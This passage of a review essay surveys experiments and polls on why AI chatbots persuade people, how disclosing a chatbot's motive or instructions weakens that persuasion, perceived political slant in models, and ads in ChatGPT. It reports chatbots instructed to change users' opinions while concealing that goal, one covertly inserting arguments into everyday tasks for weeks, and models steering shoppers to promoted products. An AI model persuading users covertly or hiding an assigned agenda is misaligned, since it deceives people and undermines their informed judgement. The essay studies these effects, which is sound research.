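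People don't neatly separate an advisor's competence from its aims. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In the first experiment, participants whose advisor had been consistently wrong gave average ratings of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. They knew it was unreliable but couldn't tell whether it was ignorant or deceptive, though it had in fact been instructed to mislead them. So when people stop relying on a chatbot after it makes mistakes, they may have come to doubt its ability, its aims, or both.

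An explanation can help people judge a machine's ability separately from its priorities. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had participants go on a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Both explanations restored ratings of the partner's ability, but only the admission of error restored ratings of its benevolence and integrity. The results were the same for robots and virtual humans, so people can consider a machine capable while distrusting its priorities. But the partner put the mission first rather than trying to profit from the participant, and these results concern ratings of the partner, not how far participants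 took its advice.

Another approach is to keep the advice good but reveal a motive. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, did this with human advisers in six experiments with 1,766 people. Disclosing a conflict of interest made people think worse of the adviser's character, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. Competence therefore doesn't fully protect a human adviser from suspicion.

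The closest equivalent with a chatbot is *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two providers of the same virtual index fund, each of which charged a fixed fee per purchase and took a percentage at the end. One choice was always objectively wrong, but it was hard to see which. For example, if someone invests 50 each time and provider A charges 1 per purchase and takes 10 percent at the end, that leaves (50 − 1) × 0.90 = 44.1 before any change in the index. If provider B charges 5 and takes 4 percent, that leaves (50 − 5) × 0.96 = 43.2. Since both funds follow the same index, A is better whatever the market does. With 100 to invest each time, B would be better.

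Compared with no advice, a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people who chose the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was neutral for some participants, while for others it supposedly belonged to their bank, which had a disclosed interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. The bank's chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

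This result counts against the no-agenda view and fits the idea that people follow a chatbot because it seems able to do the calculation. It fits equally well with the view that arguments persuade, because the chatbot could explain the fees in conversation. Investors also chose a provider only once, so they had no record of good or bad advice to judge the chatbot by. Those who distrusted the bank but couldn't compare the fees had little besides the chatbot's advice to rely on.

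An experiment could separate trust in a source's competence from trust in its disinterest by varying its track record and motive independently. Participants would get several pieces of advice, with feedback, from a source that was either nearly always right or often wrong. Half of each group would then learn that someone profits from their next choice, and the other half that nobody does. Everyone would then get the same final piece of advice. If only the track record affected how many people followed it, competence would be the better explanation. If learning that someone profits made people less likely to follow the more accurate source, they must have been relying partly on its disinterest.

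The design would also need human advisers. On the no-agenda view, disclosing an agenda should reduce a chatbot's influence more than a person's, because people already half expect a person to have one. The pattern of mistakes could also be informative, since two chatbots that are wrong equally often could give people very different reasons for doubt. In Birnbaum and Stegner's terms, random mistakes show a lack of expertise, while mistakes that always favour the bank show a bias.

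No published experiment appears to have varied both a source's record and what people heard about its motives. Jones and colleagues varied only the record, and Greubel and colleagues only the motive. In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine plan to show 180 people conflicting answers from an AI and a human, and to vary which source they describe as more accurate. That should show whether people still favour one kind of source when they have information about its accuracy, but the plan doesn't include a motive for either.

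## What happens when people are told that the chatbot has a motive

Keeping the chatbot the same and changing only what people believe about its aims tests the no-agenda view more directly than changing the speaker's label. Three experiments from 2026 come close to this test. In all three, some kind of notice made a chatbot less persuasive, and in two, another kind made no detectable difference.

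### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared two kinds of notice. Identity disclosure, which European Union law has required of chatbot providers since 2 August 2026, tells people that they are dealing with an AI system. Intent disclosure tells them what the system's instructions are meant to achieve.

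The 1,500 participants, all British adults, each rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the policies from the pool that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, picking ones on which people had been fairly easy to persuade. The chatbot always argued for the policy, and was instructed to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

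One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their partner was a chatbot. The third group's card also warned that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the policy it would argue for, and said it had been told to hide this goal. This group could read the chatbot's instructions below the warning. Participants who got a card had to spend at least ten seconds on it, and a banner repeated its main point throughout the chat.

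Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points without a card, 13.1 points with the identity card and 6.3 points with the intent card.

The small difference between 12.6 and 13.1 could just mean that the study was too small to find an effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and the data ruled out both a reduction and an increase of 3.7 points or more. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated that the identity card changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This is much better evidence that the label does nothing than Gallegos and colleagues had, since their interval included a loss of almost 3 points.

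The identity card probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. When asked afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of each group said they had been talking to one. Nearly 30 percent of the people who saw no card wrongly remembered seeing an AI label.

The intent card reduced persuasion by 6.77 points compared with no card (95% confidence interval 4.36 to 9.19). The estimates went in the same direction for all 60 policies, but the statistical method makes such agreement more likely because it pulls the estimates for individual policies toward the overall average.

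People who saw the intent card also agreed more strongly that their partner had been trying to influence them (a measure of persuasion knowledge), by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the identity card. They reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points, and 15.5 percent openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7 percent in the other groups. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder toward the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. They sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no card (3.4 against 3.0), rather than cutting the conversation short.

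This roughly matches Friestad and Wright's model of how people cope once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. But participants rated the policy again before they answered the questions about counterarguing, so someone who had not changed their mind could have concluded that they must have been arguing back.

The people who saw no card don't fit the no-agenda view well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so these people had good reason to think that someone wanted their support. They scored 4.63 out of 7 on persuasion knowledge, above the midpoint, yet their attitudes still moved by 12.6 points. The intent card raised persuasion knowledge by only 0.57 points compared with this group, but it halved the attitude change. This may be because the card told people about the motive before they had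 heard any arguments. Or perhaps people minded the chatbot's orders to hide its goal more than the goal itself.

### A warning about chatbots in general

The notice in Orchinik and Rand's two studies was shorter and didn't mention the particular chatbot participants talked to. It warned that language models can have motives and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It also said that the models make honest mistakes and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second study, another group read this warning plus a sentence stating whether the chatbot in their own conversation had instructions to make them agree or disagree with a particular question.

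In the first study, with 1,992 participants, the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.81 points. The outcome was an average of four attitude questions about housing and a choice of whether a $100 donation should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that favours zoning reform. In the second study, with 1,216 participants, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the version that named the direction reduced it by 3.50 points, which just reached it (p = 0.046).

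Naming the chatbot's goal had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The second study was too small to rule out a modest extra effect, since each estimate could be off by more than 3 points. But the result resembles Wood and Quinn's finding that, for human speakers, warnings about intent and warnings about the speaker's position worked about equally well.

Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the chatbots' effect by 48.1 percent (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). They averaged percentages because the chatbots moved people much further on some topics than on others. When they averaged points instead, the warnings reduced the effect by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average. The estimate of roughly half depends on how one combines the topics. Some of the 8.4 points presumably came from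 random variation in people's answers, which no warning can remove, so the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed may be larger than either figure.

Orchinik and Rand also asked people before and after the conversation how much they trusted generative AI. The warnings lowered this trust by 0.83 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers see this as good news, because a warning that made people distrust everything a chatbot told them would also make them reject its accurate answers.

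The same result is a little surprising if people had believed that chatbots have no motives. The warning was about language models in general, so anyone who learned from it that they can have motives should have trusted them less afterward. Perhaps people already knew that a company can program a chatbot to take its side, but didn't think of it while chatting. In that case the warning reminded them of this rather than correcting a mistaken belief. That would also explain why a few sentences were enough, and why the detail about direction didn't help.

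### A chatbot that leans toward the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison gave people a reason to think that ChatGPT was against them in particular. They surveyed Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes means one fewer for citizens. About 93 percent of respondents held at least one. The 2,144 people in the final sample then discussed one of their beliefs for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

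Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- an undirected caution, which explained that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts and called them "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth"
- a light warning, which claimed that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the side the participant opposed and might bias its answers
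- a heavy warning, which added information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison based the heavy warning on real donations. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. Compared with the blank screen, the heavy warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95% confidence interval 16 to 40) and the light one by 23 percent (9 to 35). The heavy warning reduced complete reversals proportionally more. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34.4 percent gave it up entirely after the blank screen and 22.1 percent after the heavy warning.

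To find out how people had resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the transcripts two at a time and judge in which one the participant was more argumentative. They combined thousands of these judgements into a score for each person. People who had read the heavy warning argued more and wrote more. They showed little sign of losing interest or brushing the chatbot's points aside. If they had decided that a biased source wasn't worth listening to, they would probably have written less.

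The undirected caution had almost no effect. According to the appendix of an earlier version, DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), it weakened the correction by 0.017 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.058. This is 0.026 points on the 0 to 4 scale, or about 2 percent of the correction's effect. The study could have missed a reduction of up to about 17 percent, but both partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than the caution did.

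This seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand, whose general warning worked well. The wording may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand wrote about motives, persuasion and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's caution described bias as a remaining flaw that developers were trying to fix, which may have reassured people as much as it worried them. If so, people respond to the idea that someone is trying to influence them, and a reminder that chatbots are imperfect is not enough. That would favour the explanation based on motive over the one based on competence. But the studies also differed in their topics and chatbots, and only an experiment comparing the two notices could show whether the wording was responsible.

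The partisan warnings also test more than motive. The light warning described a chatbot that had picked up a slant from its training data and might pass it on "inadvertently". In Wood's terms, this is a knowledge bias, which even a sincere speaker can have. Only the heavy warning pointed to a person behind the chatbot with political loyalties, and it reduced persuasion by just 5 percentage points more than the light one. Most of the reduction came from participants' belief that ChatGPT was slanted against their side, without any suggestion that somebody stood to gain.

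People who read the heavy warning also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards (*d* = −0.10) and were less willing to have one challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20). So a warning can affect people's attitudes to chatbots even after the conversation, at least when people are told that a named product favours the other side.

### How much persuasion survives

No notice in these experiments came close to stopping the chatbot from persuading people.

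| Notice | Share of the persuasive effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Identity disclosure (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | All of it |
| Intent and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 50% |
| General warning about persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | 54% |
| Undirected caution about bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 98% |
| Light partisan warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 77% |
| Heavy partisan warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 72% |

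The most remarkable result came from the participants shown the intent card. They had read the chatbot's instructions, knew which side it would argue for, and saw a banner repeating that it was there to change their opinion, but they still moved 6.3 points toward its side. They may have had good reason to, because an automated fact-check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims as accurate. A resident who knows that the quarry company is behind the chatbot can still learn something true about dust from it.

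In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of shopping, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored product even though they knew that the chatbot would promote some products.

People can also recognise a chatbot's motive without being told about it and still change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some American voters discuss universal basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their position, while others chatted with one about autumn. The basic income group rated the chatbot much more biased than the autumn group did (by 1.28 standard deviations) and much more intent on persuading them (by 1.55). Yet their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to a swing of 21 percentage points on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

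Velez and colleagues also tried hiding the motive. For eight weeks, a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks slipped in arguments about basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Users barely noticed, rating it only 0.13 standard deviations more intent on persuading them than an ordinary chatbot, and their views moved by just 0.034 standard deviations. Hidden and open motives can't be compared fairly here, because 40 percent of these users never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the result does show that a chatbot that seems to have no agenda persuades people little if it hardly argues.

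The three warning experiments also give a rough idea of how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect might come from its apparent neutrality. If a notice removed only the belief that the chatbot has no agenda, the persuasion lost would be the part that depended on that belief. That would be about half of the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and about a quarter in DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

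Such estimates could overstate how much seeming neutral contributes to persuasion, because a notice may make people more suspicious of the chatbot than they would be of an ordinary stranger. They could also understate it, because some people don't take the notice in. Only 79 percent of those who saw the intent card could recall what it had disclosed. Assuming that the card had no effect on the others, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among people who did take it in, which would leave about a third of the effect the chatbot had without the card.

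People may also read a notice and not believe it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 310 people tried a chatbot for mental health support. Some were told beforehand that it had no motives, and 79 percent of them believed this. Others were told that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and only 44 percent of them believed it. People may find it natural to think a machine has no motives, or the participants may have doubted that a university would have them use a malicious chatbot.

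### Other reasons a warning might work

Warnings make human speakers less persuasive as well as chatbots, even though few people would assume that human speakers are disinterested. A drop in persuasion after a warning therefore doesn't by itself show that people had assumed the chatbot was disinterested. Wood and Quinn found that warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 0.38 standard deviations in experiments that mostly predate chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent card reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.25 standard deviations, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning reduced it by 0.22. If chatbots benefited from an unusual absence of suspicion, warnings should reduce their persuasiveness more than they reduce people's, but these figures don't show a larger drop for chatbots.

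The comparison is crude, because small early experiments often exaggerate effects and the old studies used different messages. In the older research, warnings had no effect when the topic had little to do with people's lives, but the intent card halved persuasion on policies that participants rated only about 43 out of 100 for importance. Perhaps a blunt notice shown for ten seconds and a permanent banner can make up for a lack of interest in the subject.

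Participants may also guess from a warning what the researchers hope to see. Someone who has just read "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" may conclude that a sensible participant would resist, and answer accordingly. The undirected caution is some evidence against this explanation, since it was also a warning and changed nothing, but it gave people no particular direction in which to resist. People's behaviour in the chat can't rule the explanation out either, because a participant who wants to appear independent can argue with the chatbot as well as report an unchanged opinion.

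In all three warning experiments, people answered in the same session as the warning. A disguised follow-up like Walster and Festinger's would reduce this problem. It would also show whether the effect of a warning wears off, as the disadvantage of a distrusted source did in the Yale experiment.

Each notice also changed several beliefs at once. The intent card revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to conceal the goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the three. People may react mainly to a chatbot hiding that it is arguing for a policy, rather than to the arguing itself. Orchinik and Rand's notice mentioned honest mistakes and inaccurate answers alongside motives, so some of its effect may have come from doubts about the chatbot's competence.

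The experiment by Greubel and colleagues suggests that it may matter whether people are also told about concealment or manipulation. Investors in the experiment learned that the bank had an interest in their choice, but nothing about either of these, and its chatbot still persuaded them about as well as a neutral one. However, they were comparing fees, which is a different task from judging a policy.

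A live chatbot also can't be kept fully constant, because even with the same instructions it replies differently to a participant who argues back than to one who agrees. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found about two checkable claims per message, with similar accuracy, whichever card people had seen, but the arguments could still have differed. Some of the lost persuasion may therefore come from worse conversations, for instance because the chatbot kept defending a figure and never made its best point.

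### The missing experiment

These studies lack a human speaker. To find out whether people are less suspicious of machines in particular, researchers would have to vary both the apparent speaker and the disclosed motive while keeping the arguments the same.

Suppose four groups of residents discuss the quarry in a text chat. Two groups think they are talking to a person and two think they are talking to an AI. In each pair, one group also reads a notice that the quarry company pays for the conversation, chose the arguments and will profit if residents vote for the pit. The other group learns nothing about who is behind the conversation. A chatbot could write all the replies, as in Ballot and colleagues' study, so that the supposed person and the AI argue equally well. The notice should not mention methods, mistakes or concealment, so that it changes only what people believe about the motive.

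The four views of why chatbots persuade predict different results.

| Why chatbots persuade | With no motive disclosed | When the motive comes out |
|---|---|---|
| They seem to have no agenda | The AI persuades more than the person | The AI loses more, and its lead shrinks or disappears |
| Their arguments are good | The two persuade about equally | Both lose a little, by similar amounts |
| Their arguments overcome distrust of machines | The person persuades more | The person loses at least as much as the AI |
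| They seem competent | The AI persuades more | Neither loses much, and the AI stays ahead |

If people distrust machines, revealing a motive might hurt a human more than an AI, because people are already wary of the AI. Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI, so a human would have more perceived neutrality to lose.

If chatbots persuade because they seem to have no agenda, the notice should reduce the AI's influence more than the person's. Suppose the AI moves people by 12 points without the notice and 6 with it, while the person moves them by 9 without it and 6 with it. The notice reduces the AI's influence by 6 points and the person's by 3. The 3-point difference is the part of the AI's influence that came from people suspecting it less than they would suspect a person.

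A difference in points can mislead, however, if the AI starts far ahead. If the AI drops from 12 points to 6 and the person from 8 to 4, the AI loses 2 more points, but both lose half their influence. That could happen if suspicion makes people discount every argument by the same proportion. Researchers would need to decide in advance which comparison to use, and the no-agenda view would be better supported if the AI lost more by both measures.

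As a check, researchers could add a third kind of notice, telling some participants that nobody behind the conversation has anything to gain from the vote. If people already assume this about an AI, the reassurance should make a person more persuasive but hardly change how persuasive an AI is. It would also help with the problem of participants guessing what the researchers want, since a reassurance doesn't encourage anyone to resist.

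No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot trying to persuade them has a motive. The closest work, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), reports five studies of how people react when a company puts an AI or a human in charge of enforcing its ethical rules. People generally preferred the AI and suspected it less of having ulterior motives.

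In the fourth study, 601 people read about an athletic shoe maker whose suppliers were monitored by either an AI or a human executive. Half of them also read that the monitor had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. With this information, people's intention to buy the shoes, measured on a seven-point scale, fell by nearly the same amount for both monitors: 1.36 points for the AI (from 4.85 to 3.49) and 1.34 for the human (from 4.53 to 3.19; p = 0.957 for the difference). The AI therefore kept its advantage, which Nyilasy and colleagues had expected the information to eliminate.

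This counts somewhat against the no-agenda view. People started out less suspicious of the AI, as the view assumes, but learning of a motive raised their suspicion of the AI no more than their suspicion of the human. However, the monitor wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and people may have blamed the company for appointing it. The notice also described past misconduct, which is worse than having something to gain. And even after reading the notice, people suspected the AI less than the human, with average ratings of 4.84 and 5.34 out of 7.

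Nobody has run the full experiment with a persuasive chatbot, perhaps partly because comparing two losses takes many more people than measuring one. Judging by the precision of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's estimates, four groups of 500 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the losses only if it were at least about 5 points, which is most of the effect of their intent card. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take around 12,000 people, still less than a sixth of the number in the experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in Britain.

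## Whether people think chatbots are neutral, and whether they are

The no-agenda view assumes that people believe chatbots have nothing to gain, but surveys suggest that opinion is divided. When the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 Americans in June 2025 whether generative AI was a "neutral" tool, 39 percent said no, 35 percent said yes and 26 percent were unsure (*Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, 2025).

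The "yes" option included the statement that everything depends on how people use the tool, so someone could choose it and still expect a quarry company to use a chatbot for its own purposes. Even the 35 percent may therefore overstate how many people think that chatbots serve nobody's interests.

People sound warier when the question is about politics. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 57 percent of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Republicans were slightly more trusting than Democrats. But the question combined accuracy with bias, so someone who thinks chatbots make things up would give the same answer as someone who thinks they take sides.

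Chatbot users trust news from chatbots more than the public as a whole does. In surveys by the Reuters Institute, 20 percent of people worldwide trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37 percent trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44 percent among chatbot users and 17 percent among non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them.

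Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States for *Action, Ease & Personalization*. All of them used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. An American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't give biased information. An Indian user called them "nothing but a library". Others worried about bias, and one suspected that chatbots might promote products without disclosing a financial interest.

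Several of the 53 interviewees thought a chatbot was unbiased because it drew on many outlets with different views. This reason for trust differs from the machine heuristic because it depends on the mix of sources and would apply equally to a well-read librarian. Whether the chatbot is unbiased also depends on how it weights those sources, a question only one interviewee raised.

### Never having thought about it

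Many people seem to have no settled view on whether chatbots are neutral, so some who tell a pollster that they are may have formed that opinion on the spot. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, participants rated ChatGPT's political bias after it had argued with them, and most of those who had seen no warning still had no strong opinion. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party, but after a short partisan warning the difference was no longer statistically significant.

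The interviews by Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues are consistent with this. Few interviewees understood how chatbots produce answers, and one wondered where the information came from, then said, "I don't know." They checked answers mostly when an answer contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Many took links as proof of accuracy and didn't open them. Hardly anyone seems to have checked an answer because of who might profit from it.

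The large group of people without a clear opinion, at least, probably don't firmly believe that chatbots are neutral. They may just never become suspicious, as in Friestad and Wright's model.

### Trusting the chatbot more than the company

People also trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025 surveys, 55 percent of people trusted AI chatbots and about 34 percent trusted AI companies. The pattern held in three rounds of about 1,000 people each.

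Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the surveys asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, while the question about companies was whether they do what is right. A person could object to how a company treats its workers and still think its chatbot gives good advice.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans see wealthy investors and big corporations as AI's main beneficiaries. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 59 percent distrust companies on AI. Neither survey asked whether people think a company's interests affect the answers they get, and someone could be cynical about OpenAI's investors without connecting them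 with a reply about mortgage rates.

People are more cautious about using chatbots to decide how to vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate, and 56 percent said they never used chatbots to get information about politics. Adults over 65 were much less comfortable than those aged 30 to 49.

### What readers notice in the answers

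Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 contentious political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and judge their political slant, without telling them which models had written them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the study collected 180,126 evaluations, and both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views.

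Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. The slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as large as in Google's. On average, people did not rate models from Google or DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as significantly different from neutral. They rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most left-leaning, although Musk promotes its chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI.

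The researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025. Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok now seemed the most left-leaning of the major models and that only Google's Gemini had no noticeable slant. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which he gives results by party.

Democrats and Republicans agreed, so the results are hard to dismiss as partisan grievance. If people thought every source favoured the other side, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right. But the study measured slant against readers' own sense of what is neutral, and an answer that follows the evidence can still seem slanted. This is less of a problem for questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts but disagree about which values matter most.

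The study also asked people to look for slant and gave them a second answer for comparison. A person at home who asks a chatbot about school vouchers has neither. So most people may see a slant when researchers ask about it, but few may think about it otherwise.

Westwood and colleagues hid the source of each answer and found that readers in every political group rated answers they thought were unslanted higher in quality than answers that leaned their way. In an experiment by Zoizner and colleagues, which asked people which source they trusted more, people preferred their own side's news channel to an AI outlet. These results can both hold if people like balance when they see it but still choose a source because it is on their side.

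### Measuring slant without a panel of readers

In June 2026, the Washington Post put questions from the same study to six newer models and asked for answers of at most 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post's account is Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results for each model.

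| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer.

The 30-word limit probably exaggerated the slant, because it left little room for a second view. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings. But Gemini usually gave both sides within the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the slant.

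Other tests find bias too, though not always in the same direction. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In Denmark, researchers had several chatbots fill in the questionnaires that election candidates complete. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports their conclusion that chatbots are biased and that voters shouldn't use them for political advice.

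The companies' own measurements are more flattering. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions. A month later, Anthropic published a test of whether a model helps equally well with the same request made from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 89 percent and Grok 4 96 percent.

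Hall thinks both studies are serious work but objects that the companies used their own models as judges. He and his colleagues found that models' ratings of bias often differ from those of American readers.

Grok scored as even-handed in Anthropic's test, as the most left-leaning model in Hall's and as mainly right-leaning in Forum AI's. Some of the disagreement may come from changes to Grok between the tests, but the tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for and against rent control and still favor one side when asked whether rent control is a good idea.

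### A model that wants nothing

The interviewee may have been right that chatbots don't have opinions but wrong to conclude that their answers can't be biased. The quarry company's leaflet has no opinions either, but it can still serve the company's interests. A chatbot's answer is disinterested only if nobody who shaped it stands to gain from it.

Political slant in a chatbot doesn't prove that anyone intended it. A model may pick up a slant from its training text by accident, or someone may build it in deliberately for their own gain. The user sees the same slanted answers in both cases.

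The most direct way to give a chatbot an agenda is through the instructions written by the company that builds a service on the language model. Users normally don't see these instructions, which can include what to recommend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models from five developers all steered shoppers toward the books the models were instructed to promote.

Companies that deploy chatbots don't always get what they want, though. Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the Washington Post's test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Getting a model to recommend a particular product seems easier than changing the slant of its answers on every subject.

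Training can give a model a slant before anyone deploys it. Companies choose the text a model learns from and pay people to rate its answers, then train it to produce answers like those rated highly. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, scored as more culturally progressive than models anyone can download. This may reflect how companies tune their products, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

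Such a slant can affect people who only ask for facts. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia entries, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request. On related political questions, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and the GPT-4o readers averaged 3.57.

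The difference is small, and the researchers chose events obscure enough that few people had firm views on them. Wikipedia may itself be slanted, so the experiment shows only that GPT-4o's summaries moved readers further left than Wikipedia's did. But nobody had told the model to persuade anyone, and participants had no persuader to suspect.

### Advertising

Sam Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. More than 1.2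 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, although subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads.

ChatGPT's ads appear in labelled boxes, separate from the answer. OpenAI says that they don't influence what ChatGPT tells people and that advertisers can't see conversations. When the ad test began, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had responded to. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model now infers what a user wants over several messages before an auction decides which ad to show.

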